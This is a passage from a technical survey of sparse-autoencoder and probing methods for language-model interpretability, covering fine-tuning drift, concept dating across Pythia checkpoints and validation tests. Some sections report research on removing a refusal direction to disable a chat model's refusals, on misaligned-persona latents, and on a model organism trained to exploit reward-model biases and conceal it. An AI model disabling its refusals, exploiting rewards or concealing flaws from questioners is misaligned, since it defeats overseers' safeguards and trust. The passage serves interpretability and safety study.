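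*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more widely, using three layers in each of six base models and their chat versions. Switching the input from ordinary text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change of text therefore caused more of the deterioration than fine-tuning did.

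Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens on which the two models' activations differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. The SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well, but with different latents. Only 10–50% of the latents active in either model on such a token were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts and changes when they are active, which they call feature drift.

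Their measurements are compatible with drift but don't exclude new concepts. On the tokens they selected, the SAE's squared error was 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the two models' activations. Some of that error would exist without fine-tuning, but some could come from directions that the dictionary lacks. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the old latents match the chat model's features, since partly random dictionaries can reconstruct activations fairly well. A change in the active latents need not mean a change in concepts either, because adding an adjective can change which latents are active in a single model. Comparing activations that differ by the same amount within one model would show how much the active latents change without fine-tuning.

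Their case study of refusal provides more direct evidence. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild it for Gemma 2 2B from the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful prompts:

| Latents chosen by their activity in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of responses still safe after removing the rebuilt direction |
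|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | about 10% |
| The base model | 0.34 | about 70% |

Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's latents disabled refusal about as effectively as removing the original direction. The chat model therefore depends on directions that the SAE had already found in the base model. Only 5 of the 64 latents that responded to harmful prompts were the same before and after fine-tuning.

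But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be new, or the SAE could have missed it in the base model. The model could also have learned to recognise requests it should refuse by combining old directions, as in the New York City example. In that case, the concept could be new even if all the latents were old. Finally, the prompts for the chat model included its conversation markers, while those for the base model did not, so some of the difference in latents may reflect the format.

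A compromise is to let the old dictionary change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with an SAE trained on the original model and then fine-tunes the SAE as well. A latent can then move towards a new direction, which a fixed dictionary does not allow.

### Persona latents

Fixed dictionaries have also helped researchers study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. OpenAI researchers attributed this behaviour in GPT-4o to latents for "misaligned personas", such as a toxic or sarcastic character. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

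The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on each chat model before any further fine-tuning. The models were then fine-tuned on examples of bad medical advice. The analysis measured how this fine-tuning changed the average activations just before the model's reply, and ranked latents by how closely their directions matched that change. The 200 closest included latents for villains, manipulation and "jailbroken" AI characters. Removing ten selected latents from each model significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero.

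This supports the view that fine-tuning strengthened directions the models already had. Three fine-tuning runs from different seeds also gave similar lists, with 145 of the top 200 latents for Llama and 158 for Qwen appearing in all three. However, no selected latent had a cosine above about 0.14 with the overall change, so none accounts for more than about 2% of the change's squared length. The rest of the change includes whatever the models learned about medicine, and possibly new directions that an old dictionary has no latents for.

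Many of the latents that became stronger in models trained on bad medical advice also became stronger, though usually less so, in models trained on good medical advice. The bad advice may therefore not explain the whole increase, and a stronger "villain" latent is not enough to show that a model has learned to behave like a villain. The post suggests, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these latents and any further training partly releases them.

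The SAE's training text also affected which latents it contained. The main SAEs were trained mostly on ordinary text and conversations, with examples like those that cause emergent misalignment making up about 0.5% of the data. An SAE trained without these examples still had relevant latents if its data included conversations. One trained only on ordinary text seemed to have substantially fewer, so a search with that SAE alone could have missed much of what changed during fine-tuning.

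### Concealment latents across three stages

With models saved at several stages of fine-tuning, researchers can check when a latent becomes active. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* applies this method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have a hidden flaw. The model first learned from documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, and finally to resist questions about doing so.

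An earlier analysis had found 43 latents that were more active on answers that concealed the flaw than on answers that confessed it. Hoffend followed four of them across the three stages. The table gives the average activation on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones:

| Latent | Documents about biases | Training to exploit them | Training to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
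| 33404, absent in the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes sign during training | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that latents associated with deflection emerge only after the last stage. The answers, the dictionary and the analysis were the same throughout, so the change must come from the model's weights rather than from new text or a retrained SAE. This is an advantage over studies that train a new SAE for each stage.

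It is less clear what changed. A latent with a difference near zero wasn't necessarily inactive, since it could have fired equally on both kinds of answer. The model also read each answer without the question, so it wasn't concealing anything at the time. Latents for polite appreciation and stock self-descriptions may respond to phrases in the concealing answers, much as a supposed reasoning latent can respond to the word "wait". Hoffend averaged activations over the whole answer before applying the SAE, and admits that this may have blurred the sparse pattern that SAEs rely on.

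The way the latents were selected may make them seem to appear later than they do. The earlier analysis selected latents that distinguished the answers in the deceptive model, so it could have missed any that mattered at an earlier stage and then faded. The answers also came from a dataset whose name suggests it supplied the training examples for the last stage. If so, the model may have reacted differently because it had trained on those answers. Testing the model on new answers about the same flaw would address this.

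The study also lacks a control like the good medical advice. Training the second-stage model for just as long on harmless conversations would show whether the deflection latents become more active because the model learns to resist questions or would do so after any further training. Hoffend describes the results as correlational and did not test whether removing the latents makes the model more likely to confess.

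## Dating when a concept is learned from pretraining checkpoints

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. A few developers publish checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from this stage. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, taken at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. A researcher can look for the first checkpoint that has a latent for a concept and treat that step as when the model learned it.

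Dating a concept this way works only if the researcher can recognise the same latent in different checkpoints, and if the latent first appears when the model learns the concept. Three study designs match latents across checkpoints in different ways, and each can produce wrong dates.

### Following a latent through training

The simplest design trains a separate SAE on each checkpoint and then pairs up latents with similar directions. But two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint share only some of their latents, so a latent can be missing from one checkpoint's SAE and present in the next even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose that once the model has a concept, each new SAE has a 42% chance of containing a matching latent, which is the overlap Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M. The first match then comes 1.4 checkpoints late on average, and at least three checkpoints late about 20%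 of the time. Searching many checkpoints also creates more chances for a false match, which can make the date too early.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid having to match latents between checkpoints. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one's weights. Latent 500 in one SAE therefore descends from latent 500 in the SAE before it. In one run on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million training tokens and each later one only 5 to 15 million.

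The justification is that one training step changes the activations only slightly. If the learning rate is η, gradients are no larger than G, and activations change by at most L times any change in the weights, then one step moves an activation vector by at most about ηLG. But the checkpoints in this run were up to 5,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between checkpoints is up to 5,000 times as large.

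Inherited latents are a likely source of error in this design. Each SAE starts with latents that suited an earlier checkpoint, and brief training may leave one in place after the model has stopped using it. A new concept may also not get a latent until one becomes free. A latent can also keep its number while its meaning changes. Latent 20242 at first fired on "firm" in both "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the final checkpoint its strongest examples were all companies. Its presence at step 0 therefore doesn't show that the model had the concept of a company by then.

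Xu and colleagues also ran the process backwards from the final SAE, so that each SAE inherited latents from later checkpoints instead of earlier ones. If inheritance had created the pattern, this should have changed it, but the overall curves kept their shape. This supports the general pattern, but doesn't show that an individual latent would get the same date in both directions. Xu and colleagues consider strict tracking of the earliest latents infeasible.

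The third design is a crosscoder trained on all the checkpoints at once, in which each latent has a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. Researchers treat the norm of that direction as the latent's strength at that checkpoint. Latents don't need to be matched across checkpoints, but the sparsity penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero, as in Complete Shrinkage. The crosscoder may therefore date a concept too late if it starts weak and grows stronger.

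### One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, by Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of this kind. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints (all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 later ones). The largest crosscoder had 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B. All the checkpoints processed the same 800 million tokens, so differences between them can't come from differences in the text.

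Some latents were present from initialization, as one would expect from the results on random-weight networks. They made up the majority in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. Their decoder norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Most of the other latents began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some of these formed abruptly and others gradually, and they peaked at many different times.

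Once formed, most latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This isn't the same as 60% of training, because the checkpoints are much denser near the start. A latent that formed at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would be present for 90% of training but in only 12 of the 32 checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues also compared each latent's directions at different checkpoints. Directions before and after step 1,000 were almost orthogonal, and after that they turned more slowly. Some of this apparent turn could come from the crosscoder, because the comparison covered latents that formed during training. Most of these had very small decoder norms before step 1,000, so their directions at that stage may be mostly noise. If the model did turn its directions this far, a researcher who trained separate SAEs and matched their latents by direction would find few matches across step 1,000 and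 might conclude that the model had replaced nearly all its concepts.

To test whether more complex concepts form later, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 of the newly formed latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across many contexts). The correlation between this rating and the time of a latent's peak was 0.31. This is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing. If both quantities were normally distributed, the more complex of two randomly chosen latents would peak later about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if complexity and timing were unrelated.

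Groups of latents chosen by fixed rules appeared in a clearer order in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most induction latents, which help the model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Some of the latents also affected the model's behaviour. Removing a few tens of them disrupted its choice between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Different latents contributed most at different points in training, so the model seems to have kept the ability while changing the mechanism behind it.

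A concept can also pass from one latent to another. Three latents in the largest crosscoder fired on long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. Anyone who found only the last of these three latents would have dated the concept far too late. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one active latent for this concept, but larger dictionaries divided it among more latents over time. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and found them mainly among latents that fire often.

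### How well decoder norms track probes

All these dates assume that the decoder norm is a good measure of whether the model has a feature. Ge and colleagues tested this on a crosscoder with 6,144 latents for Pythia-160M. For each latent and each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent fired. If the norm is a good measure, the probe's error should fall as the norm rises. The correlation between the two averaged −0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents.

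This is strong agreement about a latent's general course, but it still allows sizeable errors in the date. Suppose a probe's error drops abruptly at step 1,000 and the norm jumps at step 3,000. The two disagree at only two of the 32 checkpoints, so their correlation is still −0.87. If the norm jumped at step 6,000, the correlation would be −0.72, which is within one standard deviation of the average.

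The probes were also trained to predict when a crosscoder latent fires, which is computed from the combined activations of all 32 checkpoints, including the last. The test therefore shows that the norm tracks how easily one can decode the latent's firing, not the concept in its label. If a latent labelled "plural nouns" missed half of all plural nouns, the probe would be trained to miss them too. An independent check would use sentences in which people had marked the plural nouns.

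### Checkpoints in threes

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) date latents by their effect on behaviour. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from three models with about a billion parameters each, choosing checkpoints around jumps in grammatical accuracy or changes in the activations. In Pythia-1B, accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000.

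For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would shift the model's preference from the correct verb form to the wrong one. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the sum across all three:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |effect at c| ÷ (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|)

These are examples from Pythia-1B:

| What the latent seems to detect | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
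|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents for particular word fragments tended to matter early in pretraining, and latents for grammatical categories tended to matter later, even after accuracy had stopped rising. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that early latents for single languages were later replaced by latents shared across languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

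RelIE is closer than the decoder norm to measuring representation in the "used" sense. But because it is a ratio of absolute sizes, it doesn't show whether a latent helped or hurt, or how large its effect was. With three checkpoints, it also gives only wide intervals for when a latent began to matter. For example, the value of 0.99 for prepositions shows only that the latent began to matter for this task between steps 2,000 and 143,000. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions, and that their gradient-based estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal effect.

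### Emergence thresholds from a fixed dictionary

Another option is to train one SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did this for 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, using about 26,000 exam questions. Their SAE had 512 latents, with only one active on each question. They linked latents to nine school and university subjects by comparing each latent's label with the subjects' names.

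Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were at the end. In between, the share fell by 31.8 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features or that training had temporarily become less effective, but they didn't test either explanation.

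Exactly one latent can be active on each question, so a low share means that the same few latents were active on nearly every question. The model may still have represented the other concepts. A shift in the average activation could produce this pattern. A rotation of the concept directions could too, because the SAE measures each concept along the direction the finished model uses.

The dates for individual subjects are even less certain. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had active latents from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that this is because numerical, symbolic and formal language is common in the training text. The number of latents per subject could also explain the difference, since the five early subjects have between 12 and 29 each and the four late ones between 3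 and 7. If each latent independently had a 3% chance of being active early on, a subject with 29 latents would have a 59% chance of at least one being active, compared with 9% for a subject with three.

A single latent, labelled "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", could produce the whole split between early and late subjects, because it counts towards all five early subjects and none of the late ones. History's three latents are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". Their inactivity before step 10,000 is very weak evidence about when the model learned any history.

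### Dating the output layer

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row of weights per token and turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed these rows through training. They fitted one crosscoder to all 32 of their checkpoints instead of using separate SAEs, because matching latents between dictionaries from different seeds is error-prone.

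Their inputs are weights rather than activations. The row of weights for "cat" belongs to the same token at every checkpoint, so the crosscoder covers the whole vocabulary and the result doesn't depend on a sample of text. The result still depends on which checkpoints are chosen. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onward.

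The timing of the overall change was much more stable. He et al. combined six measures, such as how far decoder directions turned, and looked for the period when the measures changed most together. Of 21 Pythia dictionaries, 20 gave the same period, from step 512 to about step 1,600, and the other gave a neighbouring one. Measures that used no dictionary put the largest movement just before this period.

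The study also explains why a model's behaviour may not show when it learned a concept. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are" because the subject is plural. By training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify almost perfectly from the final activations whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural. The model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance, because the readout could not yet use that information. The team also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Such gaps closed sooner when the readout learned faster, with little effect on the final loss.

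This matters for RelIE, which measures a latent's effect through the readout. A latent with no effect at an early checkpoint may carry information that the model can't yet express. Induction may show a different kind of delay. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues dates an abrupt change in induction ability to 1–2% of the way through training in large models, which would be about steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. Most of Ge and colleagues' induction latents arose well after that. The dates come from different models, but some of the difference could be because later latents took over from earlier ones.

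### When a latent and a probe give different dates

A latent can appear long after a concept becomes decodable, because the concept must account for enough of the variance to be included in the dictionary. In an invented example, a concept occurs on 0.1% of tokens and its direction grows stronger during training, while the total variance stays at 10. A latent for the concept reduces the reconstruction error by roughly the concept's frequency times its squared strength. The least useful latent in the dictionary reduces the error by 0.01 per token, so the new latent must reduce it by more than that to replace it.

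| Step | Strength of the concept | Probe accuracy | Error a latent would save | Share of variance | Latent in the dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% | No |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.4% | 0.001 | 0.01% | No |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | over 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.06% | No |
| 10,000 | 4 | over 99.9% | 0.016 | 0.16% | Yes |

The probe is accurate at step 1,000 because the noise along the concept's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.2, which puts a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 at 2.5 standard deviations from each group's mean. The probe is given equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how much variance the concept explains across ordinary text. The SAE's loss does depend on that variance, and the latent therefore appears 9,000 steps after the concept becomes decodable.

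A larger dictionary would give an earlier date. If its least useful latent saved only 0.005, the concept would have a latent by step 5,000. The date could also change without any change in the concept. Suppose the concept's strength had been 4 from step 1,000 onward, but latents for single tokens, left over from initialization, each saved 0.02 until they began to decay. The concept would then get a latent only after one of them became less useful.

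Real models show signs of such a gap. In Pythia-6.9B, probes could decode subject number by step 512, before most of Ge and colleagues' latents for that model had begun to form. The comparison isn't direct, because the probes used the last layer and the crosscoder used a middle one. Dating a concept with a probe also requires a baseline at step 0, since even a random network carries information about which token it has received.

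Conversely, a latent can become narrower later in training. Suppose that at step 20,000 a latent labelled "animals" fires on all 1,000 mentions of animals in a test set. By step 80,000, the directions for dogs, cats, horses, birds and fish have become strong enough for each to get its own latent. Through absorption, these latents also include the general "animal" direction, so the original latent stops firing on the 850 mentions they cover. It now fires only on the other 150 and might be relabelled "unusual animals".

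Someone tracking the latent would conclude that the model had lost most of its general concept of animals, but a new probe trained at each checkpoint might identify 99% of the mentions at both steps. Retraining is important because a probe from step 20,000 could fail at step 80,000 if the model's directions have changed, even though the concept is just as easy to decode.

### Trends and single dates

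The average date across many latents can be fairly accurate even when the individual dates aren't. If each date is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, averaging 100 dates on a logarithmic scale gives a result that is typically wrong by about 12%. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the latents share, such as a delay caused by a small dictionary.

The best-supported trend is that Pythia's representations change greatly in roughly the first 1% of training. The crosscoders on activations and on readout weights both show this, as do measures of the readout that use no dictionary. The exact step is less certain, since Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. The timing may also be specific to how Pythia was trained, because the learning rate stopped rising at step 1,430. In OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found the largest change 1–3% of the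 way through the main training stage, but it couldn't be clearly distinguished from chance.

The trend from single tokens towards broader concepts also has good support, since Xu et al., Ge et al. and Bayazit et al. all found it with different methods. Some of it could be an artifact. If broad or complex concepts are rarer in the text, the model has to represent them more strongly before the autoencoder learns a latent for them, so they will seem to form later even if the model learns them at the same time as simple ones.

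Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure that doesn't require a latent at the early checkpoints. They took the 25 examples on which each latent fired most strongly at the end of training, and measured how similar the model's activations on those examples were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations on random examples. For single-token latents the similarity was high from the start, while for broader concepts it usually started lower and rose gradually. The measure can fail when all activations become nearly parallel, as they briefly did in one GPT-2 model, because related examples are then no more similar than random ones.

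If a single latent's label is accurate and its SAE reads only one checkpoint, the latent shows only that the concept was decodable by that checkpoint. The model may have had the concept much earlier, and may have begun to use it before or after the latent appeared. A crosscoder latent gives a less reliable latest date for decodability, because activations from later checkpoints can make it fire.

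## Tests to run before claiming that a concept is represented or was learned

A latent can match a concept because the search found a match by chance, because the text contains a cue that correlates with the concept, because of how the SAE works, or because the model represents the concept. No single test rules out all of the first three explanations. The procedure below starts with the tests that take less work, so that most weak candidates fail before it requires training more SAEs or repeating the analysis at other checkpoints.

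| Step | False positive it removes | False positive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and its sense of "represented" | A claim that shifts to fit the results | Any error in the evidence itself |
| 2. Select latents on one dataset and test them on another | A latent that won the search by luck | A cue that runs through both datasets |
| 3. Try counterexamples | A latent that tracks a cue someone suspected | A cue nobody thought of |
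| 4. Repeat over seeds, widths and L0 | A latent peculiar to one dictionary | A bias that all SAEs share |
| 5. Run null models | A latent that appears without any learning | A latent for a related concept that the model did learn |
| 6. Train a probe | A concept that seems new only because the dictionary had no latent for it earlier | Information that a probe can read but the model ignores |
| 7. Intervene, with matched controls | A latent that the model ignores | An effect along a direction the model does not normally use |
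| 8. Repeat at every checkpoint | A concept that the model had all along | A wrong date within the gap between checkpoints |

### Fixing the claim and testing the label

"The model represents false statements" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that one latent at layer 12 separates false from true factual statements in English, with an AUROC of at least 0.8 on topics not used to choose the latent. Before seeing the test results, the researcher should write down this claim and how large an effect would count as evidence that the model uses the latent.

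The kind of input used in a test matters because a latent may respond to less than its label suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. This latent is good evidence only for a claim about the English phrase, not for one about living rooms in general.

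Testing on a second dataset removes the selection effect, and shuffling the labels shows how large it is. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) randomly divided their texts into groups of the original sizes 200 times, each time recording the largest difference between two groups in any latent. A candidate latent's difference between the real groups has to exceed these maxima.

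Neither method helps if the same cue appears throughout the data. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Giving every text the same ending would expose the mistake, just as inserting trigger words exposed many supposed reasoning latents.

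### Changing the dictionary and the network

When a latent appears in some dictionaries but not others, the type of dictionary that lacks it suggests a cause. A latent missing only from narrow dictionaries may stand for a rare concept, and one missing only at low L0 may have been mixed with correlated concepts. A latent that appears with some seeds but not others may be an arbitrary division of a region of activation space.

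The researcher has to repeat the whole search in each null model (a random network, a partly frozen SAE or a model trained without the concept) and keep the best latent. Comparing a chosen latent from the trained model with an average latent from a random one would favor the trained model, because only its latent was selected by a search.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe can use any direction in the activations, including those with no latent in the dictionary, so it is a better test of whether a concept is decodable. But because a probe is trained, it may learn the task itself instead of reading something the model has computed.

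Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes had to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

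| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the probe with a hidden layer also learned most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

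*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using baselines but objects to control tasks because they are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested it was the most selective. One explanation is that a random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain. Learning the tags may then reflect what the activations contain as well as what the probe can memorise.

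A more useful control keeps only the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful cue. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. A similar control for false statements would shuffle the labels within each topic.

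When researchers can name a concept and label examples of it, ordinary probes usually detect it better than SAE latents do. Across 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe on SAE latents beat ordinary probes on only 2.2%. In a smaller comparison on 60 datasets, the SAE probe could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text instead of only at the last token, and it beat ordinary probes on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. Ordinary probes therefore often succeed where latents fail, which shows that the concept is decodable even though the dictionary has no good latent for it.

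A probe and a latent can also agree because both respond to the same misleading cue. On the ChatGPT data, the ordinary probe responded most strongly to punctuation too, so its agreement with the latent would not have confirmed that either detected AI writing. Label errors, however, affect only the probe's training, because SAEs are trained without labels. In a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote better than the probe did.

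### Removing a latent

Even a perfect probe cannot show that the model uses a concept. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that scores based on activations are a poor substitute for an intervention. When a statistical coefficient determined which SAE directions to test, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects of steering, and they had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

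The simplest intervention is to remove a latent by setting it to zero and see how the output changes. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the original activation with it can change the output even with every latent intact. To avoid this problem when measuring accuracy, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, added the reconstruction error back after each removal.

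They studied three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents, on tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. For each task, they removed a group of latents that fired on nearly all the examples. They then removed 20 other groups of the same size, whose latents fired about as often and as strongly. All the examples were ones that the intact model answered correctly:

| Task and SAE | Latents removed | Accuracy after removal | Average accuracy after matched removals |
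|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning labels defined in the prompt, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Copying a word, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The first result is strong evidence that the model uses the group. In the second, removing similar latents accounts for 1.7 of the 4.3 percentage points lost, so a study without controls would have overstated the group's importance. Twenty controls are also few if a researcher tests many candidates, because a latent with no special role has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 by luck. About five out of 100 such latents would do so.

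If removing a latent changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because other latents may have the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly suppressed three latents in a small Qwen model. Its recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one latent was suppressed, but suppressing all three replaced their content with placeholder words.

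A bug can also cause a null result. In a toy model built for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one latent pointed in the opposite direction to the feature it matched. The code treated them as aligned, so it steered the model backwards, and the measured effect was exactly zero. Running the same code on a latent with a known effect can catch such errors.

### Transferring a latent between inputs

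A transfer test copies part of the model's state from one input to another. If a latent represents a statement's falsity, copying its value from the run on a false statement into the run on a true one should make the model treat the true statement as false. Controls can copy the same value into other latents that fire about as often.

The effect of copying a direction also needs a reference for comparison. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no training and shows what the network itself produces there. Researchers often train a direction to have a large effect and then find that copying it changes the output more than copying the whole state does. On movie reviews, one trained direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did.

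Replacing the state along one direction can move the answer more than replacing the whole state, because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 and one direction moves it by 3, the rest of the state must move it by about −2. The larger effect does not mean that the direction isolates the concept better. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared. Choosing the latent with the largest effect from a big dictionary could inflate results similarly, so the final measurement should use new pairs of inputs.

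A direction can have the right effect even if the model never uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second would but is always 0 on real inputs, so the output depends only on the third.

On an input of 1, the numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we copy values from a run on an input of 3, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers. The two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would if the copied direction carried the input.

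Copying the whole state also gives 3, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's reference would not reveal this mistake. Copying only the first or only the second number would reveal it, because the output stays at 1 in both cases. Nobody knows in advance how to divide a direction in a real model into such parts, and researchers disagree about how well this kind of dormant pathway explains results in real models. SAE directions may be less prone to the problem than directions trained for their effect, because a component that never varies in real activations usually makes reconstruction worse.

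### Steering

Steering often adds a direction at a strength the model never produces itself, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, so successful steering shows only what the direction can do at that strength.

The effect of steering can also change with its strength, so a test at one strength can miss part of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in the Qwen model whose top examples were statements such as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a high positive strength the disclaimers vanished, although, judging by the latent's label, they should have become more common. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

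Steering along random directions of matching size is a useful control, but it also affects the text. In the same study, it reduced the variety of words by about a third. It rarely caused the placeholder text, however, which appeared in 6 of 2,400 completions, compared with 7 of 72 when the researchers suppressed the three latents together. Since almost any large intervention changes something, the comparison has to focus on the particular kind of change. Common checks for repetitive or overlong text missed much of the damage.

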